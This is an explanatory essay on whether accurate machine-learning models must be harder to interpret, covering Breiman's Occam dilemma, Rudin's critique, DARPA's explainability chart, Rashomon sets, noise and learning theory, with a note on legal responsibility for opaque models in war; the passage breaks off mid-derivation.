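# The trade-off between accuracy and transparency in AI systems, and what it means for legal responsibility in war

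## What is the claimed trade-off between accuracy and transparency?

The claimed trade-off between accuracy and transparency is that the AI models which make the fewest mistakes tend to be the hardest for people to understand. Writers also call it a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, performance and explainability, or sometimes accuracy and simplicity. The mild version of the claim is that this tendency exists, and the strong version is that difficult problems require a model nobody can understand. People often argue for the mild version and then conclude that the strong one is true, which is a large part of why the subject is confusing.

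### Models and their accuracy

A model here is a function that turns data into a prediction, a score, a label or a piece of text. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define it as a fixed function with parameters, which are numbers set beforehand by fitting the function to past measurements. Machine learning automates this fitting, which practitioners call training. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation and a large neural network are both models, and the physicists treat size as the basic difference between them.

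A model should be judged by how often it is right on new cases, because a flexible enough model can fit past data well just by memorising them. The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman learned this as a consultant in the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. According to *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001), the team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted their equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The equations raised too many false alarms, and the project failed. With less data, an analyst can hold back a random tenth, fit the model to the rest, count the errors on the held-back tenth, and repeat the process a hundred times.

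Such tests estimate a quantity that Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, write as

$$R(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y),$$

the probability that model $f$, given a new case $X$, returns something other than the true label $Y$. Accuracy is one minus this number. It need not be possible to reach 100%, because outcomes often depend on things nobody measured. Statisticians call the effect of those unmeasured things noise.

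### Four models, from readable to unreadable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of the trade-off claim, likes to show a model that fits in four lines. An algorithm called CORELS derived it from criminal records in Florida, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints it whole:

- If the person is 18–20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
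- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A defendant can check this by hand, and can also see what it leaves out (the seriousness of the current charge, for one).

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a little richer. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights:

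$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{priors}) + \dots$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's age curve adds 1.2 to the reoffending score at age twenty, 0.3 at thirty-five, and zero from forty-five on. Anyone can see that the score drops by 0.9 between twenty and thirty-five, whatever the other inputs are. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, also uses age and reoffending to show that a plain linear model cannot fit this pattern, because it must change the score by the same amount for every year of age, while the real risk drops and then levels off.

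A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and a small one is as easy to follow as the rule list. For a 1992 competition in reading handwritten numerals, Amit and Geman built more than 1,000 of them. The questions in each tree were about small geometric features of the picture, and its output was a probability for each of the ten digits. The program averaged these probabilities over all the trees and picked the digit with the highest average. Breiman reports an error of 0.7% on 50,000 test pictures, near the human limit. A person could follow any one of those trees, but not the average of more than 1,000. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees instead of averaging them, are hard to follow for the same reason.

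A neural network is even harder to interpret. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold. One can print out every weight, but there may be billions of them, and a single weight usually doesn't represent a recognisable concept such as "prior offences". Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attribute the difficulty to the model's size, the form in which it represents information, and the way its inputs interact. An input's contribution to a network's output can depend on all the other inputs, whereas in a linear model it stays the same regardless of their values.

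The thousand trees and the network are opaque because they are too complicated, but a model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Rudin also reports that the four-line list above does about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The claimed trade-off is about complexity, since secrecy doesn't make a model more accurate, except perhaps by stopping people from gaming it, an argument Rudin doubts.

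### Breiman's dilemma

The usual reference for the claim is Breiman's 2001 essay, subtitled "The Two Cultures". Breiman complained that most of his fellow statisticians assumed a simple equation for how nature produced their data and seldom tested its predictions. A small second culture, mostly outside statistics, judged models by their predictions alone. One lesson he drew from this second culture was that "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict", which he called the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests of trees an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

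He had numbers. On ten data sets he compared a single tree, grown by his own 1984 method CART, with a forest. Six of the ten give the flavour:

| Data set | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest was more accurate on all ten datasets. Among the six shown here, its margin ranged from about one percentage point on diabetes to nine on letters and nearly eleven on digits, so even the original evidence for the trade-off does not show that simpler models lose a fixed amount of accuracy.

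Rudin points out in her 2025 essay that CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, which 1984 computers could not have done. Breiman's table therefore measures the accuracy gap between forests and CART trees, not the gap between forests and the best small tree. Rudin argues that this second gap mostly disappears on noisy problems, because they allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of them simple. Her argument seems strongest for problems like diabetes and weaker for letters and digits, which look more like the image problems on which she grants that complex networks dominate.

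Breiman himself thought people could have both, by going for accuracy first and then finding out why the model works: "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." One of his examples used the records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, which his biostatistician friends told him doctors could interpret, was wrong about survival 17.4% of the time, hardly better than the 20.6% error rate from predicting that every patient lives. A random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. Breiman also scrambled one variable at a time to see how much the forest's errors rose, and found that either of two closely related variables carried nearly all the predictive information on its own, while the regression had pointed to different variables.

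### The DARPA chart

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, charted the trade-off that Breiman had argued for. On 11 August 2016 its programme manager David Gunning briefed researchers who might bid for money under a new programme on explainable AI. His slides, Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, included a chart that plotted common AI methods by "Prediction Accuracy" and "Explainability". It showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the reverse. Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in a later account of the programme, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

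Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She doubts that a fair experiment, running several algorithms on one data set, would produce such a chart. Comparing a 1984 tree method with a 2018 deep network, for example, would not justify the conclusion that interpretable models are less accurate. She adds that people revise the data during real projects. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any given version of the data. The team made larger gains when it could read a model, notice that something was wrong with the records, and correct them.

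DARPA's 2016 slide labels the chart "notional", and Gunning and Aha repeat the label. The chart was part of a pitch for research into techniques that would be more explainable while keeping a high level of performance. Funding that research would make little sense if the trade-off were unavoidable. Rudin's criticism therefore applies more to the people who later treated the chart as a finding than to DARPA.

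A survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, states that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. Schwartz and colleagues open their November 2026 paper with the same tension and explain that simple models are readable only because they can express fewer functions, so they cannot learn some complicated relations. *Improving Explanations* (April 2026), however, calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious in the literature" and reports the opposing view that it is sound in theory but seldom seen in practice.

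### A tendency or a necessity?

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, restates the trade-off in terms of sets, and this makes it much easier to see what anyone would have to show. Let $H$ be all the models under consideration, $L(h)$ the error of model $h$, and $h^*$ the best of them. The accurate models are those within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$H_A = \{h \in H : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

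Let $H_C$ be the models in $H$ that count as interpretable. Since $H_C$ is part of $H$, its best member cannot beat $h^*$ on the same data, but it can tie or come within the margin. A trade-off exists only when $H_A$ and $H_C$ have no member in common, and Fazelpour calls it a mistake to assume this in advance. The argument from Schwartz and colleagues about expressing fewer functions shows only that the best interpretable model cannot beat $h^*$. Whether there is a gap, and how wide it is, depends on the problem.

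The claimed trade-off is that, in practice, the most accurate models tend not to be interpretable. The claim would be supported if, on many real tasks and with equal effort put into both kinds of model, the best opaque model repeatedly beat the best interpretable one on unseen cases by enough to matter. Repeated ties would count against it, and a single result would be weak evidence either way.

The necessity claim is that for complex problems, no interpretable model is ever among the most accurate. One interpretable model that matched the best opaque ones on a problem everybody agrees is complex would refute it. Supporting it is much harder, because failing to find a good simple model does not show that none exists, as the history of CART suggests. Good support would be either a proof that no small model can come close or a long record of competent people trying and failing to find one.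 Crook and colleagues rely on such a record from image recognition and language. The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Crook and colleagues claim that better performance necessarily means less explainability for some real-world tasks, which is a much weaker claim than one about all complex problems. Rudin allows that a high-stakes task requiring a complete black box could exist, but says that she has not met one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance.

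The word "complex" also needs care. Mumuni and Mumuni sensibly note under their chart that it assumes complex problems, and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. But if the only test of complexity is that simple models did badly, the necessity claim becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone work out which kind of problem they have.

Neither version of the trade-off accounts for the labour needed to build an interpretable model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that making such a model as accurate as its opaque rival usually takes a good deal of specialist knowledge, so the trade-off is really between interpretability and labour. Rudin agrees that the labour is needed and thinks it is worthwhile when the stakes are high. An organisation that says it had to use an opaque model may mean only that it lacked the people or the time to build an interpretable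 one.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

All of this assumes that we can say which models belong in $H_C$, but there is no agreed way to decide. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) mentions one set of criteria that ranked decision trees low on interpretability, which would nearly reverse the order in DARPA's chart. Schwartz and colleagues measure both accuracy and transparency. Their models answer easy cases with a small tree and pass hard ones to a black box, so they can plot the error rate against the share of cases passed on. But this share shows only how many answers come from the tree, not whether a particular reader can follow it.

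Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as a deliberate modelling choice that depends on the user and the task. A physicist can use a black box as a fast substitute for a slow simulation, as long as it reproduces the simulation's results, but cannot rely on one to announce a discovery. A GAM that an engineer understands at a glance may mean nothing to a defendant, who needs to know whether the court has his record right. Gunning and Aha concluded that explanations need testing on people, by measuring whether users predict the system better, trust it appropriately and do their own work better with it. Nobody had run such tests to place the methods on the chart's explainability axis.

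Lawyers who write about armed conflict have taken the trade-off claim from computer science. They use it to explain why armed forces adopt models that nobody can understand, and why it may then be hard to determine who is responsible for an unlawful attack. A commander who could not foresee an opaque model's error has at least some basis for an excuse if the task really required such a model. But if a transparent model would have performed as well, using the opaque one was a choice, and a legal inquiry can examine who made it and why.

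## Does a more complex problem necessarily need a more opaque model?

Nobody has proved that complex problems need opaque models. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, write that they know of no proof even for the milder claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict. They contrast this with research on fair algorithms, where a 2016 theorem shows that two popular statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible. They argue that a similar theorem about interpretability would be hard to state because accuracy has a precise definition but interpretability means different things in different settings. Other researchers have made more progress by fixing one definition of interpretability and working out the consequences, and some of their results partly support the claim that complex problems need opaque models.

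### The case for the claim

The first argument for the claim follows from Fazelpour's sets. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can tie with the best model overall but never beat it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) build on this argument in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* without defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody can sort the models into interpretable and not interpretable without looking at the training data. The argument applies to a learner with unlimited data, which can find the best model in each set.

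Since a transparent model may be as accurate as an opaque one, the claim that complex problems necessarily need opaque models also requires a reason to expect a gap in accuracy. The usual reason, which Schwartz and colleagues give, is that simple models can express fewer functions. Gambhir and colleagues call the range of functions that a type of model can approximate its expressivity. They note that neural networks have an enormous range, which a series of universal approximation theorems establishes.

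A counting argument suggests how large the loss might be. Ten yes/no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations. A function has to answer yes or no to each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ functions, a number with 309 digits. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, bounds how many functions can have short descriptions. A description is a string of bits, such as a computer program, and the number of strings with $k$ bits or fewer is

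$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} 2^i = 2^{k+1} - 1.$$

Each string describes at most one function. Fewer than $2^{1000}$ strings are shorter than 1,000 bits, so they describe less than one function in $2^{24}$, or about 1 in 16 million. For nearly all the other functions, the shortest description is about as long as a list of their 1,024 answers.

The argument still holds if a description only has to be right on three-quarters of the combinations. By an inequality that Rao uses, any given description is that accurate for a randomly chosen function with a probability of at most $e^{-128}$. There are fewer than $2^{160}$ descriptions shorter than 160 bits (about twenty characters of text), so the chance that any of them is that accurate is below 1 in 26 million. Rao states the result for descriptions almost as long as the full list, but the proof supports it only up to about 18% of that length.

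Rao also proves a "complexity gap": any explanation much shorter than the shortest description of a model must differ from the model on at least one input. Rao concludes from results like this that no regulation can simultaneously secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the gap theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of "shortest description", and a single disagreement in a billion cases satisfies it. The theorem is also about copying a given model rather than solving the problem the model was built for, so when a short rule disagrees with a neural network, the rule may be right.

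### Why counting proves too much

A function picked at random from the $2^{1024}$ has no pattern. Its outputs for 900 of the combinations give no information about the other 124, so a neural network trained on the 900 could only memorise them and guess the rest. Opaque models therefore do no better than transparent ones on the typical function in the counting argument.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the data sets people care about compress very well, whereas almost no data drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much. It also reports that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions. The problems that machine learning can solve therefore belong to the small minority with a pattern. This greatly weakens the counting argument for the claim that more complex problems need more opaque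 models, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a pattern can be far shorter than the full list of answers and still be much too long for anybody to read.

Similarly, more inputs do not necessarily require a vastly larger model. Rao shows that one can match a smoothly varying function to any tolerance by dividing each input's range into steps and storing one value for every cell of the resulting grid. With ten inputs and ten steps each, the grid has ten billion cells. But if each input makes a separate contribution, as in a generalized additive model (GAM), ten curves with ten values each are enough, for a total of 100 numbers. One needs the full grid only when one knows nothing about the function except that it is smooth.

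### Complexity depends on the vocabulary

The parity of ten yes/no inputs is "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes". A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs 1,024 leaves to compute parity, because flipping any single input flips the answer, so every branch must test all ten. A tree with 512 leaves that stops after nine tests is right only half the time, because the answer still depends on the tenth input. Yet parity can be defined in one short sentence, and a tree that could test whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd would need only that test.

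Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this dependence in general. They take some yes/no classification, which might come from a neural network, and fix a set of simple questions. Then they ask how deep a tree of those questions has to be to approximate the classification. If the set of questions is simple enough (in a technical sense), they prove that there are only three possibilities:

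- For some data, no tree gets arbitrarily close.
- Trees can get as close as one likes, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions of the data.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

There is provably no middle case in which the trees have to grow steadily deeper, at some predictable rate, as one demands more accuracy.

The paper's example is a ball in space, where the task is to say whether a point lies inside it. A decision tree that tests only a point's height can't do this, since points inside and outside the ball can have the same height. A tree that can test which side of any flat plane a point is on can get as close to perfect accuracy as one likes, but the number of planes it needs should grow as the data crowd towards the ball's surface. If there is an empty gap around the ball, the surface of a many-sided solid fits into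 the gap, and a tree of fixed depth that tests points against the solid's faces makes no mistakes. One could add that a tree that can test the distance from the centre needs only one test. Only the available tests and the data differ between these cases. The fixed depth could still be very large, and the theorem doesn't cover how much data or computing a learner needs to find the tree.

So calling a problem complex means little without saying which terms the model can use. Finding the right terms is a large part of the specialist work that interpretable models require. Rudin recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman's 2001 essay that he could avoid the Occam dilemma by using medium-sized trees with an interpretable GAM in each leaf. This combination can express functions that neither a tree of that size nor a single GAM can, and a person can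 still read it.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) goes further. It derives mathematical conditions under which a model can be both fully expressive and interpretable, and calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design". But Gambhir and colleagues hold that a highly complex model is uninterpretable by definition. I think most of this disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. If it means small, interpretable models necessarily lose expressivity, but they may not if it means having a certain kind of structure.

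### A long model can still be readable

Length is a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand, though the counting arguments rely on it, as Rao says explicitly. An accountant can check the overtime rule in a 100,000-line payroll program by reading the forty lines that compute it, as long as the programmers wrote the program in separate parts with clear names. The routines that scramble data in cryptography take up only a page or two, but nobody can tell from reading one what it will output for a given input. A neural network is harder to understand than the payroll program because it lacks parts that a person can check one at a time.

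Someone who reads a program piece by piece may follow every part and still not foresee what the parts will do together. But the accountant can answer the question about overtime, and nobody can get a comparable answer by reading a network's weights.

Some models are harder to read than others of the same size. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) treat reading a model as a series of steps, in which a person takes in a tree one split at a time or a linear formula one coefficient at a time. They compare two trees that sort a sample of 50 irises into two species. Each tree has three splits and misclassifies two flowers, so the two are equally interpretable if measured by the number of splits. But the first split in one tree already sorts the flowers quite well, while the first split in the other leaves a high error and only makes sense once the reader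 has seen the rest.

### What changes when data are limited

The subset argument assumed unlimited data. With a limited sample, a learner usually misses the best model in its class, and it tends to miss by more when the class is large, because more of the models in it fit the sample by luck. To see the effect, split the error $R(\hat h)$ of a model learned from the class $H$ into parts:

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h) - R^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

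The irreducible error $R^*$ is what even a perfect model would get wrong because of noise. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model in the class, and it stays the same however much data the learner has. Estimation error is the further loss from not finding that best model. (Dziugaite and colleagues count the irreducible part as approximation error. Separating the two makes it easier to see what the choice of model can affect.)

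Here is an invented example with an irreducible error of 20%. All figures are percentages of cases.

| Data | Class of models | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Flexible | 20 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 26.0 |
| Little | Interpretable | 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| Much | Flexible | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.4 |
| Much | Interpretable | 20 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 22.1 |

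With little data, the interpretable class is three points ahead, even though the flexible class contains a better model. With more data, the flexible class ends up 1.7 points ahead. Two teams working on this problem with different amounts of data could therefore honestly report opposite conclusions about the trade-off.

Dziugaite and colleagues measure the size of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For a learner that picks the model with the fewest errors on its sample, the estimation error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is the number of examples, so halving this limit takes four times the data. If $m$ is far larger than the flexible class's $d$, estimation error hardly matters, and a trade-off appears only if the interpretable class has a noticeably larger approximation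 error. With less data, restricting the learner to interpretable models may reduce estimation error by more than it increases approximation error, which makes the interpretable model more accurate. They think this explains why some papers on healthcare prediction describe a trade-off while Rudin and others report interpretable models that are just as accurate or even more so.

When a class contains a model that makes almost no errors, its estimation error can shrink like $d/m$, where $d$ is the dimension of the class and $m$ is the number of examples. This is much faster than the usual $\sqrt{d/m}$, and it can favour flexible models. Suppose, ignoring constants, that the flexible class has a dimension of 100, the interpretable class has a dimension of 25, and there are 10,000 examples. At the slower rate, the limits on estimation error are 10% for the flexible class and 5% for the interpretable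 one. But if only the flexible class contains a nearly perfect model, its limit falls to 1%. No model is nearly perfect on a noisy problem, which is one reason why simple models do relatively well on such problems.

The 5.8 points of estimation error in the table are also not inevitable, because a large VC dimension permits a large estimation error but doesn't guarantee one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes double descent, in which the error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as models grow, and benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predicts well. Researchers have proved that benign overfitting can happen in some simple settings, such as linear regression with more coefficients than data points, but only under certain conditions. In other settings, overfitting clearly makes predictions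 worse. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes flexible models' good predictions to "soft" preferences, meaning that many different solutions are possible but training favours some over others. Scarce data therefore don't guarantee that an interpretable model will predict better, since a flexible model with suitable preferences may also do well on a small sample.

Complex models have an advantage when the function to be learned is complicated, the data cover most of the values the inputs can take, and there are enough examples to train a flexible model. If any of these conditions fails, the extra flexibility brings little benefit and may make the model less accurate. In a tightly controlled industrial process, for example, the sensor readings may rise and fall together within a narrow range, so a simple formula may capture all the information in the data.

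### The price of interpretability

What an interpretable model gives up in accuracy is something one can measure on a given problem, and Bertsimas and colleagues call it the price of interpretability. They find the lowest error achievable at each level of interpretability and plot the results as a curve. In their main example the task is to predict average test scores at California schools in 1998–99. They start from a formula that uses only the percentage of pupils with subsidised lunches and improve it one coefficient at a time:

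| Step | Change to the formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Subsidised lunches only | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | Reduce the weight on subsidised lunches | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add the percentage of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

The lowest possible error was 0.095, and the four-variable formula's error was 0.002 higher. The first step brings no improvement by itself but prepares for the second, because income and subsidised lunches carry overlapping information. The comparison covers only linear formulas, so it doesn't show how much a forest or a neural network would have reduced the error.

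For one type of problem there is a proven worst-case price. Clustering means sorting points into $k$ groups without any labels to learn from, and in the version called k-medians the cost is the total distance from the points to the centres of their groups. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, call a grouping explainable if it comes from a decision tree with one leaf per group and one feature per question. They prove that the best such tree never costs more than

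$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

times the best unrestricted grouping, which is about 3.8 times for ten groups. They also construct data on which every tree costs close to $\ln k$ times the best, so the worst-case price grows without limit, though slowly. In the construction, one group has its centre at the origin and a point one step out along each axis. Any cut that separates another group's centre from the origin also slices off one of these points, and the tree then has to put that point in a distant group.

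This result is the closest thing to a proof of the trade-off, but it concerns data designed to make trees fail. Gupta and colleagues remark that more practical data often allow good explainable groupings. The result also depends, again, on the vocabulary, because each question may refer to only one feature. And it is about fitting a given set of points, so it doesn't directly establish anything about errors on new cases.

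### Good small models can be hard to find

An accurate and readable model may exist even if nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow a textbook example. Suppose the true rule is to answer yes if all the conditions on list A hold, or all those on list B, or all those on list C. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule in this form. But one can rewrite the rule as a long list of either-or conditions that must all hold, in the same way that "(a and b) or c" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (b or c)". An algorithm can learn a list of this kind efficiently, although with twenty inputs it has 64,000 candidate conditions to choose from. Both versions give exactly the same answers, so the short one is just as accurate. It is also easier to read and requires fewer examples, but learning it takes more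 computing time.

Small decision trees raise the same difficulty, because finding the best one is NP-hard: no known method solves every case in manageable time as the problem grows. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, proved that this holds even if the learner can obtain the correct answer for any input. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to learners that only need to get within some constant multiple of the smallest size. Gupta and colleagues proved a similar theorem for clustering. Even when a good explainable grouping exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one nearly as good, unless P = NP.

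These are worst-case results, and the problem is often easier on actual data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for optimal small trees. It produced much smaller trees than the usual method but took up to a hundred times as long. Shortcuts can also work very well. On a data set with 100 rows and six features, Bertsimas and colleagues needed about five seconds to find the provably best sequence of steps, while a method that makes local improvements found the same answer in 0.019 seconds. Their exact method is practical only up to about ten variables and ten steps.

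If a team has to stop searching for an interpretable model early because it lacks computing power, it may end up with a less accurate one. When such a team reports that it found no interpretable model as good as its opaque one, it is reasonable to ask how long it searched and which algorithms it used.

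## Why do simple models often match complex ones when outcomes are noisy?

A team would search longer for an interpretable model if it knew that an accurate one probably existed. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) look for a way to tell before searching, and conclude that an accurate simple model is likely to exist when a great many different models are about equally accurate. In later work, Semenova and Rudin argue that noise is a common cause of this. If both claims hold, the trade-off should mostly disappear for outcomes that nobody can predict perfectly, such as reoffending, loan default and illness.

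### The set of nearly best models

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several characters give incompatible accounts of the same killing. He used it to argue against his fellow statisticians. Two of them could fit different equations to the same data, find that both fitted well, and draw different conclusions about how nature works.

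For a formal definition, take a class $F$ of models and let $\hat L(f)$ be the share of cases in the data that model $f$ gets wrong. If $\hat f$ is the model in the class with the fewest errors, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat R_{set}(F,\theta) = \{f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\},$$

where $\theta$ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. With $\theta = 0.01$, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. Fazelpour's set $H_A$ of accurate models is the same idea applied to new cases instead of the data in hand. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

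$$\hat R_{ratio}(F,\theta) = \frac{|\hat R_{set}(F,\theta)|}{|F|}.$$

For a class with continuous parameters, such as linear formulas, one compares volumes instead of counting models.

Models in the same Rashomon set can work very differently. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted several kinds of model to credit records from FICO. Boosted trees classified 72.3% of borrowers correctly, and a small additive model 73.8%. Scrambling one input, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. Logistic regression relied most on a measure of revolving debt, which the additive model hardly used. Reading one of these models therefore shows how that model works, but not what makes people default.

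### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova and colleagues treat models as points in a space, where the distance between two models measures how differently they behave. One possible measure is the share of cases on which their answers differ. For some chosen distance $r$, the argument needs three assumptions:

- Every simple model also belongs to the complex class, as small decision trees belong to the class of all decision trees.
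- Every model in the complex class has a simple model within distance $r$.
- The Rashomon set of the complex class contains at least one full ball of radius $r$, meaning some model together with everything in the class that lies within $r$ of it.

Some simple model lies within $r$ of the centre of the ball, so it is inside the ball, where every model is nearly as accurate as the best complex model. If ten non-overlapping balls fit in the set, it contains at least ten accurate simple models. The simple class also tends to have a lower estimation error because it is smaller.

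The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every complex model has a simple model close to it. Rudin and colleagues call this reasonable because sparse trees approximate deeper ones and any boosted model can be rewritten as a single deeper tree. But that single tree may be far too deep to read. The assumption also fails when the task is to predict whether an odd or even number of ten yes/no inputs are "yes", since a tree limited to nine tests does no better than guessing.

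A large number of good models doesn't guarantee a full ball either, because they may all be near-copies of one another in a region too small to hold a ball of radius $r$. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. When they varied only the starting weights, fewer networks came close to the best, but those few often disagreed with one another more than the members of larger sets did. The pools are samples from training runs and don't test the theorem directly, but the results suggest that the number of near-best models is a poor indicator of how much those models differ.

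Measuring the Rashomon ratio of a large class of models is usually impractical, so Semenova and colleagues propose the easier check of running several quite different methods on the data and comparing their accuracy. If the methods are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set may be large, and a simple model is probably worth looking for. Similar accuracy is only a hint, because all the methods may have missed the same pattern.

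### How noise narrows the gap between models

Suppose a model has a true error of $e$, and each recorded outcome flips with probability $p$, independently of everything else. The model appears to be wrong if it is wrong and the outcome did not flip, or if it is right and the outcome did flip. Its observed error is therefore

$$e(1-p) + (1-e)p = e(1-2p) + p.$$

For two models with true errors of 2% and 8%, the last column of the table gives the standard error of the worse model's result on 500 test cases. This is how much the result typically varies with the random choice of cases.

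| Flip probability | Better model, % wrong | Worse model, % wrong | Gap, points | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 16.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 40.4 | 41.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Without noise, 500 test cases are enough to tell the models apart. At a flip probability of 0.3, the gap between them is 2.4 points, hardly larger than the standard error of each model's score, about 2.1 points. If two teams each tested one model on their own 500 cases, the worse model would come out ahead about one time in five. A careful analyst would test both models on the same cases, so that only the cases on which they disagree affect the gap. This reduces the standard error of the gap to between 1.1 and 1.4 points, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A gap of 2.4 points is then near the usual threshold for calling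 a difference real. With 50,000 test cases, the difference would be clear.

Noise also lets a model differ more from the best one and still be in the Rashomon set. If each label has a chance $p$ of being flipped, two models that disagree on a share $d$ of cases can differ in observed error by at most $(1-2p)d$. With a tolerance of one percentage point and no noise, a model is sure to be in the set if it disagrees with the best model on up to 1% of cases. At $p = 0.3$, it can disagree on up to 2.5%. A class of simple models may therefore be good enough even if it only roughly approximates the complex class.

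The same near-tie in test results can mean different things, depending on where the noise comes from. If it comes from chance events, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job, no model can get below 30% error, and the worse model makes 2.4 more mistakes per hundred people than the better one. But if clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the worse model gets the true outcomes wrong four times as often.

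### Four steps from noise to simplicity

The worked example compares two finished models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes, in four steps, how noise affects the whole process of building a model.

The explanation starts with the variance of the loss. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, a model with error $L$ has a loss variance of $L(1-L)$, which is largest at 50% error. For the better model in the table, flipping labels with probability 0.3 raises the variance from about 0.02 to 0.21. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises whenever the flip probability rises towards one half. They prove similar results for noise that varies from case to case and noise near the boundary between two classes. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy.

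Higher variance then makes training results less trustworthy. Let $N$ be the number of models that are near-best on new cases, $\sigma^2$ the largest variance among them, and $n$ the number of training cases. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every one of these models satisfies

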